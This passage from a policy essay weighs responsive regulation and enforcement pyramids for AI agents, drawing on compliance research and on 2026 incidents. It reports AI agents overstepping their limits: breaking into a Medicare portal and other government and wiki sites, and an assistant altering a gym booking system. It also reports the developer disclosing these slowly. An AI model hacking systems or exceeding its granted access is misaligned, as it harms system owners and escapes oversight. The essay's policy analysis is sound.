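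Breeden went further than Mills. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, adding that firms could not realistically keep a human involved in every action. She thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be necessary. In payments, somebody has to settle how a customer authorises an agent to make many purchases, and who bears the loss when one is wrong. In trading, many firms' agents might react to an event in the same way and make a market fall faster, even if every firm had obeyed its own rules. Breeden asked whether markets might need a way to limit or halt trading by faulty AI across all firms at once.

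Writing for Reuters, Seers (2026) called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. As recently as April, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the parliamentary Treasury Committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Her June speech raised questions and announced no new rules, but it is still significant evidence against relying on existing law for agents that trade or make payments across a whole market. It has less bearing on a shop's refund agent, whose errors mostly stay within one firm.

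### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has also relied mainly on advice. Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describes IMDA's January 2026 framework as the first state-backed one for AI agents. She adds that it does not settle questions about security, accountability and risks that spread beyond a single organisation. Breeden's trading example involves this kind of spreading risk, which advice to individual firms is poorly suited to address.

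In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The paper proposes a framework covering what an agent has authority to do, how to assess each proposed action before the agent takes it, and which records to keep in case the result differs from what anyone intended. For an agent that arranges store credit, this might mean setting a maximum loan, checking every offer against it, and recording the result of each check.

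SAFR has even less legal force than ordinary guidance. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry white paper that MAS published with financial and technology firms. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and that it does not predict future rules. MAS has separately drafted guidelines on managing AI risk, but it still called them proposed in a March 2026 release reposted by Mondo Visione. Ignoring SAFR does not itself break any rule, though Singaporean banks must still follow the laws that already govern them.

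In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but Joshi and colleagues report that standards specific to agents are still being written. NIST's voluntary general framework for AI risk sets out what an organisation should manage but deliberately leaves open how software should enforce it. A retailer could learn from such a framework that it should prevent unauthorised refunds, but not what its payment system should check. Such standards become binding only if a law or contract adopts them.

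US banks have less help than this. Joshi and colleagues point out that SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, excludes agentic AI in a footnote but keeps banks responsible for it. A bank whose agent helps to approve loans therefore gets no advice from SR 26-2 on how to test the agent, but is still responsible if it fails. Making firms responsible for results lets them choose their own methods, but doesn't show them which methods work.

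### Faults that begin with a supplier

Reed and colleagues' objection to placing all liability on one party applies here, because an operator may have to answer for risks that it can neither see nor control. A developer may keep a known weakness confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know about it. A weakness may also appear only when one company's product is combined with another's. Suppose a model reads 03/04 as 4 March, as Americans do, and the company that adapts it for British shops adds a rule rejecting returns after 30 days. Each works properly alone, but together they can lead the agent to reject a valid return of a kettle bought on 3 April, because it dates the purchase a month too early.

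The DRCF recognises this as the "many hands problem". It suggests that model developers should build the tools for monitoring and emergency shutdown, companies adapting a model should fit those tools to its particular use, and operators should oversee the agent and report problems. The suggestion is sensible, but it does not create a legal duty.

The objection is weaker for compensation. The customer bought the kettle from the retailer and should not have to work out which of three companies misread the date. Reed and colleagues themselves would still hold the operator mainly responsible. Their argument matters more for prevention, because fining the retailer does not correct the model, and the retailer may not learn what went wrong.

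Defenders of existing law can reply that contracts will pass duties up the supply chain. When financial firms outsource important work, the FCA already requires them to ensure that the supplier discloses developments affecting its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms, but they expect AI companies to resist making similar promises about agents because agents' actions are hard to predict. A small shop buying a standard product would have little power to insist on such promises.

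Regulators could strengthen the shop's position by publishing a list of what to ask a supplier for, such as known failures, test results and notice before the model changes. Suppliers could still refuse, but Reed and colleagues think official guidance would make refusing harder. The CMA has taken a small step in this direction by suggesting that businesses use its guidance in discussions with suppliers.

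Direct supervision of the most important suppliers would be stronger. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with failures and take part in incident exercises. Rathi said AI made this regime more important than ever. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year, but they also foresaw objections from foreign governments and doubted that regulators had the expertise to interpret all the information they receive.

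The regime would not have helped the customer with the kettle, even if the retailer had been a bank. It deals mainly with disruption that threatens the financial system, and a model can misread dates without ever going offline. Parliament also had to create this fairly new legal power because firms' own duties did not cover their suppliers. Supporters of guidance can accept such powers as the kind of targeted addition they allow for, but they then have to concede that making the operator alone responsible is not enough.

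### Enforcement that firms can see

Lorna McGregor, a human rights lawyer, warns that a government relying on existing law has to enforce it visibly. A retailer that has never heard of a firm being penalised for its agent's mistakes may conclude that the law is not enforced. The CMA's guidance mentions large fines but gives no example of a business fined because of an agent.

Data protection regulators have been more active. Italy's temporarily banned ChatGPT, and authorities in four countries acted against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion facial images from the internet. Both cases concerned companies that built AI systems, so they may not worry a shop that only uses one.

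After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026, one UK regulator confirmed that it was monitoring developments, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*. The Next Web adds that monitoring commits a regulator to nothing, and expects any firmer response to begin with compulsory disclosure.

The CMA is at least well placed to enforce the law on refunds. It can now decide whether a firm has broken consumer law and impose a fine without going to court first. It has also built AI agents to look for drip pricing, in which a seller reveals unavoidable charges only late in a purchase. Similar software could send test claims to shops' refund agents and record which valid ones they reject.

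## Whether firms comply when a regulator threatens to escalate

Suppose the CMA found through its test claims that a retailer's agent was rejecting valid refunds, and threatened tougher action unless the retailer fixed the agent. Responsive regulation predicts that most firms will comply. The repeated game could not test that prediction because its payoffs were invented, but researchers have studied how real firms respond, mostly under consumer, pollution and financial law.

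### A survey of Australian businesses

Australia's Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the kind of law that a faulty refund agent would break. In 2004 and 2005, Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen sent a questionnaire to 2,321 of the country's largest businesses. They received 999 usable replies, a response rate of 43 percent.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, distinguished the familiar tit-for-tat version of the theory from a "restorative justice" version, which puts more weight on respectful dialogue and repairing the harm. They measured how firms perceived the regulator's reactions over the course of an investigation, and found little sign of tit-for-tat enforcement. Where it did occur, they found a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but not their attitudes. For the restorative approach,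 they found clearer evidence of better attitudes but none of better behaviour.

Firms rarely experienced escalation, so these results don't show that it fails. But they fit poorly with Ayres and Braithwaite's expectation that persuasion backed by threats would improve both conduct and attitudes. A friendly meeting might give the retailer's managers a better opinion of the law while the agent kept rejecting claims.

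Firms in the same survey also gave their opinions of the ACCC. Allan Fels, its chairman until 2003, had publicised its cases aggressively, and business lawyers complained that his tactics were disproportionate. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, sorted 898 of the firms into three groups by their opinions. The last two columns compare each group with the firms that found the ACCC threatening, after allowing for differences such as size and resources.

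| How the firms saw the ACCC | Share of firms | Practical steps to comply | Attitudes to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening: tough, but unfair and inflexible | 46% | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
| Unthreatening: fair and accommodating, but weak | 35% | Fewer | About the same |
| Professional: both tough and fair | 19% | About the same | Better |

Responsive regulation aims to put firms in the last row, but fewer than one in five were there. Fairness without toughness was associated with less effort to comply. Compared with toughness alone, toughness with fairness was associated with a stronger sense of duty and less resistance, but not with more practical effort.

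Parker and Nielsen also looked at each opinion separately. A firm that rated the likelihood and severity of enforcement one standard deviation higher scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on practical steps to comply. It also felt a stronger duty to obey the law, which counts against the worry that threats destroy goodwill. Firms that found the ACCC accommodating took slightly more steps to comply but were also more inclined to fight it. A firm's resources mattered more than any of these opinions (coefficient 0.34).

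These findings rest on one senior person's answers about each firm, and the survey measured reported efforts to comply, not violations. Causation may also run the other way, since a company with a large compliance department may think the regulator is tough because its lawyers keep warning everyone.

### Single measures and combinations

Research on corporate crime covers far more firms, though few studies look at escalation itself. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies. Laws and punishments did not significantly reduce offending by companies when used alone. Regulatory policies, such as inspections, reduced it in some comparisons but not in others. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred offending, by both individuals and companies.

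An earlier review by largely the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found mostly modest effects. These are its averages for companies, from studies that compared firms at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Results pooled | Type of effect | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | Difference between groups | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
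| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference between groups | 0.20 (−1.10 to 1.50) |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference between groups | 0.87 (0.44 to 1.30) |
| Several types combined | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) |

Differences between groups are measured in standard deviations, so 0.87 would be a large effect if it were reliable. But the 18 correlations for the same kind of measure show a slight relationship in the opposite direction. The correlation of 0.11 for combined measures is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Simpson and colleagues also found that studies with weaker designs were more likely to show a deterrent effect.

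The result for combined measures is somewhat encouraging for supporters of the enforcement pyramid, and Schell-Busey and colleagues draw the comparison with responsive regulation. But combining measures is different from escalating. A regulator that inspected every shop and fined every offender would combine two measures without first trying persuasion. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, calls the conclusions credible and accepts that researchers must still work out how best to combine persuasion with punishment. He adds that policymakers care more about deaths and injuries at work than about the number of offences, and that other studies link inspections with fewer injuries.

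*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter with the same title as the 2014 review, reports less encouraging results for fines. They seem to work only when very high, and only in the short term.

### Why firms comply when fines are rare

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described a puzzle in American pollution control, now known as the Harrington paradox. Inspectors came rarely and seldom punished the violations they found, and the expected fine was small compared with the cost of complying. A firm that weighed only those two amounts would have broken the rules, yet firms generally complied.

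Harrington's explanation was that regulators watch some firms more closely than others. To see why this matters, suppose complying costs a shop 10,000 dollars a year and the law caps fines at 9,000. Even if the regulator inspected every shop every year and fined every violation, breaking the rules would be cheaper than complying.

Suppose the regulator keeps a watch list. Each year it inspects one in ten of the shops that are not on the list, and adds any violators to the list without fining them. It inspects listed shops every year, fines violators 9,000 dollars, and releases one in ten of those that comply. A listed shop that always cheats pays 9,000 dollars every year. If it values next year's money at nine tenths of this year's, those fines total 90,000 dollars in today's terms. If it complies whenever it is on the list and cheats whenever it is off, its total cost is about 68,000 dollars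 in the same terms. So it complies while listed, even though a year's compliance costs more than a year's fine. Over time it spends about half its years on the list and never pays a fine.

The watch list therefore achieves more compliance than the maximum fine could by itself, but the shop still cheats in half of its years. Conscience and reputation may account for some of the remaining compliance in real industries. The paradox may also be less common than its name suggests. In 2001 Norway's pollution agency found no serious violations, although four in five firms had minor ones. Norway punishes serious violations severely and minor ones lightly, so ordinary deterrence could explain both findings.

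The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a system much like the watch list. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery where, in 2011, a valve that should have been open was closed, pressure built up, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants. The EPA's system classed the refinery as a high priority violator, which brought closer scrutiny and higher fines. When the refinery had a smaller release the next year, that status doubled its fine. It lost the status in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment.

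The published version of the study by Blundell and colleagues (2020) estimated what would happen if the EPA did not escalate penalties for repeat offenders. Pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to be 519 percent higher to keep damage unchanged. These estimates come from a model of how plants decide to invest, fitted to seven years of records from almost all industrial plants in heavily polluting industries, and nobody has tested them by removing escalation in practice. They are still the best evidence that escalation changes what firms do. They support treating repeat offenders more harshly, but are much weaker evidence on whether a regulator should begin with a friendly conversation. The earlier version of the study also found that steeper escalation than the EPA already used would have had little further effect.

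### What happened to the pyramid in practice

Many regulators say they often use escalation. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite, 2015) lists dozens of examples, from food safety to aviation and tax. Ivec and Braithwaite did not evaluate whether any of the schemes worked, and they warn that some agencies may have endorsed the theory without putting it into practice.

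*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it justified the professional autonomy they already wanted. Inspectors who preferred to decide case by case could cite a respected theory in support. The pyramid appealed to scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about capitalism. But gradual escalation proved difficult in practice, and the pyramid drew attention away from the wider questions Ayres and Braithwaite had raised about regulating capitalist economies. An agency can therefore officially adopt the pyramid while its staff use only the mildest measures.

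### Australia's banks

Australia's financial regulators did stay near the bottom, according to a royal commission on misconduct in banking and other financial services, which reported in 2018 and 2019. Kenneth Hayne, the former judge who led it, found that when misconduct came to light, a bank would usually apologise, begin a slow programme of compensation, and then negotiate at length with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms' conduct. In a passage quoted by Money Management, he called the resulting penalties "immaterial for the large banks". According to the University of Queensland's summary of his findings, ASIC rarely went to court, and the regulator responsible for banks' financial soundness never did. That second regulator is on Ivec and Braithwaite's list.

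One of ASIC's milder sanctions kept it from using stronger ones. The New Daily (2018) quotes Hayne's interim report on infringement notices, which impose a penalty without a court case. A bank that paid one admitted nothing, and ASIC could not then sue or prosecute it over the same violation. In a well-designed pyramid, the regulator can still escalate after a firm accepts a mild sanction if the problem continues.

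ASIC negotiated with the four largest banks but was less patient with small firms. ifa reports that seventy percent of ASIC's enforcement outcomes came from a team that dealt with small businesses, and that most of these concerned directors who had failed to help liquidators. This seems to fit Yeung's objection that a pyramid can favour large firms that cooperate over small ones that don't.

Defenders of responsive regulation can fairly answer that ASIC never applied the theory, which requires a regulator to escalate when persuasion fails. But the theory leaves that decision to officials who may deal with the same few banks for years and who need some reason to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this danger, and wanted a public interest group to take part in the process and be able to sue if the regulator would not.

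Hayne wanted regulators to start by asking "why not litigate?" rather than how to settle. ASIC said in its response to his final report that it had already adopted this approach. In the 2020–21 financial year, courts imposed 189.4 million Australian dollars in civil penalties in its cases, up from 24.9 million the year before, according to Money Management's *ASIC secures $190m in civil penalties*. ASIC began 83 civil cases, an increase of 28 percent. It issued only three infringement notices and accepted only three enforceable undertakings, which suggests it had largely stopped using the middle of the pyramid.

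The policy was only one of the causes. In an answer quoted by Money Management, ASIC told a parliamentary committee that a 2019 law had strengthened the available penalties. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that companies contested many of the new cases only partly or not at all. The penalty totals also don't show whether misconduct fell, because they measure how much a regulator punishes and could rise while banks treated their customers as badly as before.

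ASIC dropped the slogan in August 2021. *ASIC's new Corporate Plan* (McInnes, Krechman and colleagues, 2021) links the change to the government's focus on economic recovery. ASIC's new deputy chair, Sarah Court, told InvestorDaily that litigation would remain important as one tool among several. Large penalties continued, reaching 185.4 million dollars in 2022–23 according to Parliament of Australia's *Enforcement outcomes and dispute resolution*, compared with 30,000 dollars in 2011–12. Still, the official preference for going to court had lasted less than three years. A bank that expects the next government to be more lenient has less reason to fear that the regulator will escalate to its most severe sanctions.

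### Can the EU punish an AI developer?

The EU's sanctions are severe on paper. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million. For banned practices the limits are 7 percent and 35 million euros, although smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. Regulators can also order a company to correct a system, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market, which gives them the middle levels of sanction that a "broken pyramid" lacks.

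Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough staff to use these powers. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people working on unrelated programmes. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents.

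Pay makes recruitment harder. These are the base salaries that Gardhouse and colleagues give for senior or technical roles.

| Employer | Yearly base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, and over 724,000 in some roles |

The EU can't match AI companies' salaries, and it pays less than another government does. It is also unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power to test advanced models. Without its own tests, it would have to rely heavily on the developer's evidence when deciding whether to withdraw a model, and the developer's lawyers would know this.

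The law also gives the AI Office considerable discretion. Under the Act, national authorities must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission may choose whether to intervene when the incident involves a general-purpose model. People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue under other EU laws but not under the Act itself, so a regulator that prefers to keep talking faces little outside pressure to escalate.

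Withdrawing a widely used model would also hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. If thousands of retailers ran refund agents on it, they would all have to replace the model or go back to clerks. Regulators might hesitate for the same reason they hesitate to take a television station off the air. Restricting the model for one dangerous use would be an easier threat to carry out.

### Four American proposals to block models

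The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what would happen before the government blocked a model.

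Under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the regulator could block a dangerous model, but would have no binding federal safety standards to enforce before that point. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is closer to a licence than to an enforcement pyramid. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay the company, whereas under a pyramid it would let the company carry on.

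The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see problems early, though Australia's experience with regulators who deal with the same few firms suggests that close contact is risky. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so lawsuits could put pressure on developers even when the regulator did not. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

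Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Judicial review protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and a power this drastic arguably needs some check, but "imminent" and "catastrophic" are both demanding conditions. A developer whose agents repeatedly broke into other companies' systems might cause serious losses for years without meeting either. Unless the law also gave the regulator strong sanctions short of blocking, the threat to block a model would do little to make a developer comply in an ordinary dispute.

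### How far the older evidence applies to AI agents

The older studies are most useful for judging how operators will behave. A large retailer whose agent refuses valid refunds resembles the firms that Parker and Nielsen surveyed and is subject to similar law. They left out firms with fewer than 100 employees, so their survey provides little evidence about small online shops. Such shops may have no compliance staff, and firms' resources were among the strongest influences on compliance in the survey.

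The Texas refinery is a helpful comparison because its leak was an accident, caused by a valve in the wrong position. Higher fines could not deter an accident, but they gave the owner a reason to buy better monitoring equipment. A retailer under the same pressure might pay clerks to check every rejection, even though fines cannot deter the agent. The comparison is weaker if the fault lies in the model, because the refinery could repair its own pipes but the retailer cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

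The leading AI developers probably resemble Australia's banks more than they resemble factories. Like the banks, they are few in number, can afford excellent lawyers, and provide services that many other businesses depend on. They will also deal with the same regulators for years, which favors cooperation in the repeated game but did not make Australia's banks comply. A developer that believes it must release its next model before a rival may care little about a fine imposed two years later.

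Research on corporate crime measures changes in the overall level of offending. A regulator could halve the number of minor violations by AI developers and still fail to prevent a disaster, so these findings are poor evidence for relying on escalation where one failure would be intolerable.

Managers' sense of fairness may also matter. According to *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement*, escalation depends on law matching morality, which includes agreement about who is to blame. AI agents make that agreement harder to reach. A manager who tested the agent carefully and followed the developer's instructions may feel blameless when fined for an error nobody foresaw, and may see the next warning as persecution. The regulator could reduce that resentment by fining the retailer only for failing to act once it knew of the error, as in the retailer's pyramid, but the regulator would then have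 to establish when the managers found out.

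## Whether a regulator can learn of a failure and act in time

A regulator loses little by starting with a conversation when the harm can be repaired later, as when a shop wrongly rejects refunds in March and can repay them in June. But if an agent could shut down a hospital's computers, the regulator would have to act before the first failure. This need to act early is an old objection to escalation, and it is stronger for agents because they act quickly and often out of sight.

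### Catastrophic risks and the base of the pyramid

Baldwin and Black list this objection first among their criticisms of the enforcement pyramid. They argue that when a firm's activities carry potentially catastrophic risks, a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels instead of climbing one at a time. They add that starting with severe measures can also make sense for lesser risks. If research shows that firms that ignore advice cause most of a problem, a regulator wastes time by advising them first.

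Defenders of the pyramid reply that a regulator should normally start at the base but can start higher up when it has good reason. The UK's data protection regulator already works this way. Under its enforcement policy, quoted by Reed and colleagues, it uses stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe. But it can also use its strongest powers "immediately in serious or high-risk cases" where the public needs direct protection.

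This works well for choosing a sanction but helps less with timing, because a regulator that is allowed to suspend an agent immediately still has to find out that the agent is dangerous. If it finds out from a failure, a fast agent may have caused several more before anyone responds.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and one action in 10,000,000 does serious harm. The regulator responds 90 days after the agents start work, and its response ends the problem. The expected number of harmful acts before then is

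1,000,000 × 90 ÷ 10,000,000 = 9.

If the regulator could respond within one day, the expected number of harmful acts would be 0.1, which means roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one.

| Harm from each act | Loss with a 90-day delay | Loss with a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 90,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| 50 million dollars | 450 million dollars | 5 million dollars |

In the first row, the company can compensate everyone, so the regulator can begin with persuasion. In the second, the company may not have 450 million dollars, and the victims would then bear whatever loss it could not pay, regardless of any later sanction.

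The alternative is to impose a technical constraint from the start. Let *N* be the number of actions a day, *p* the chance that an action does serious harm, *D* the delay in days and *L* the loss from each harmful act. If the constraint blocks a share *s* of harmful acts, it prevents an expected loss of *s* × *N* × *p* × *D* × *L* before the regulator would have responded. If it costs *C* in staff time and slower service, it is worth having from the start when

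*L* > *C* / (*s* × *N* × *p* × *D*).

Suppose the constraint costs $2 million and blocks four in five harmful acts. With a 90-day delay, it prevents 7.2 acts, so it is worth its cost if each act would do more than about $278,000 of harm. With a one-day delay, it prevents only 0.08, and the threshold rises to $25 million. At either delay, the constraint costs too much for harms of $10,000 and is worth having for harms of $50 million. For harms of $1 million, it is worth having with the 90-day delay but not with the one-day delay. Quicker reporting can therefore replace hard limits for harms in the middle of the range, but not for the worst ones.

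In practice, nobody knows *p* in advance. A developer that tested its agent on 10,000 tasks would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing a fault this rare. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000,000, it would need to observe about 30 million actions without serious harm, as many as the agents perform in a month of real work.

The calculation also spreads the harmful acts evenly over time. Copies of one agent have the same weaknesses, so they might cause no harm for months and then commit hundreds of harmful acts in an hour, once somebody discovers how to trigger a weakness. The average rate would be the same, but even a response within a day would come too late.

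### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A regulator could realistically take about 90 days to learn of a failure. In 2026 the Australian government took roughly that long to learn that an AI agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

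Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

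The agent was an internal OpenAI prototype that no customer had deployed. OpenAI wrote in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

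| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies know | 92 |

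OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of the 83 days before it emailed the agency. It discovered the breach while reviewing the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

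A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. New Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If a similar deadline for OpenAI had started running on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still eight weeks after the breach.

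A later case shows this more clearly. OpenAI's agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and seen non-public data about past bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents, reports that OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review. By then OpenAI was reporting incidents quickly, but it had taken more than three months to discover this one.

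The Medicare case is much better evidence about delay than about whether agents will cause a catastrophe, since the harm was small but the delay occurred even though the developer was one of the richest in the industry and the victim was a national government. Most of the enforcement that the retailer faces would not apply to this case, because no customer was there to complain and the agency learned of the breach from the developer. A technical limit on which servers the agent could reach might have stopped the breach on 19 June, without anyone having to notice it first.

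### Australia's turn from existing law

Before the breach, Australia had relied mainly on existing law and encouragement. In its April 2026 response to a Senate committee on AI, the Australian Government (2026) said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. It also said it was promoting responsible practices, and pointed to its new AI Safety Institute and continuing reviews of the law.

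Officials were still relying on guidance in August. The day after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, ASD (2026) referred readers to its existing advice on agents. Like the public, ASD appears to have been reacting to the report.

However, the government had already begun to change its policy. In July it announced a national AI framework covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy (SBS News, *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call*, 2026). It also announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI (Gupta, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*, 2026). The Medicare breach therefore strengthened a policy that was already becoming stricter, and made safety and security more central to it.

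On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all. Albanese also announced a regulator with power to enforce "significant penalties", under legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six planned obligations for AI companies:

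- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cyber security incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change.

The first obligation matters most in a case like this because it would apply while a model was still in training. A law that took effect only when a company sold or deployed an agent could miss a prototype.

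The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend). By accepting it, the government has agreed only to consider a reporting duty, and nobody has yet set the deadline or scope. The government has not released the full review, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations match the causes the review found.

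Another recommendation, on criminal law, includes the option of a "failure to prevent" offence. This would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Liability would depend on the company's precautions, so prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone knew what the agent was about to do.

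Much would depend on what courts considered reasonable. A developer that let an agent in training reach the open internet might have had a fair defence in early 2026, but that defence would be weaker now that agents have repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach.

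Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. Such a sanction belongs at the top of the pyramid. It would give developers a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but a regulator could impose it only after learning of a breach.

### Incident reports

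A regulator can learn of a failure most easily if the firm reports it. Without a duty to report, the firm decides what to disclose and when. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks but executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

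OpenAI publicly accepted that it needed to disclose more, and said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. This is partly an excuse, since a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner about a break-in. But a legal duty to report would have to define what must be reported. Requiring developers to report every unexpected action by an agent would give the regulator more reports than it could read, but if they had to report only serious harm, the regulator would hear nothing until the harm had happened.

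Near misses, such as the agent's failed attempt to get data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, are a useful middle category. Prompt reports of such attempts might help other agencies check their own websites. Near misses are also likely to be more common than harmful acts. Suppose a control blocks 100 attempts for every harmful act in the earlier calculation. The agents would then cause one serious harm every ten days but ten near misses every day, so the regulator could have a warning on the first day. The Australian review recommends that the government explore ways to encourage reports of near misses, including legal protection for those who make them.

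A duty to report does not guarantee honest reports. Baldwin and Black found that Britain's fishing quotas relied heavily on fishers' reports of their own catches, because inspectors could visit only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. Under-reporting was widespread. An AI developer could also under-report failures if nobody else can see its records.

Someone also has to read the reports. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for a day and a half, and then a weekend passed before staff began to test whether the weakness was real. A regulator that demanded notice within 72 hours would need staff to monitor the address where reports arrive, and a way to pass urgent ones to whoever could fix the weakness.

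### Logs and outside inspection

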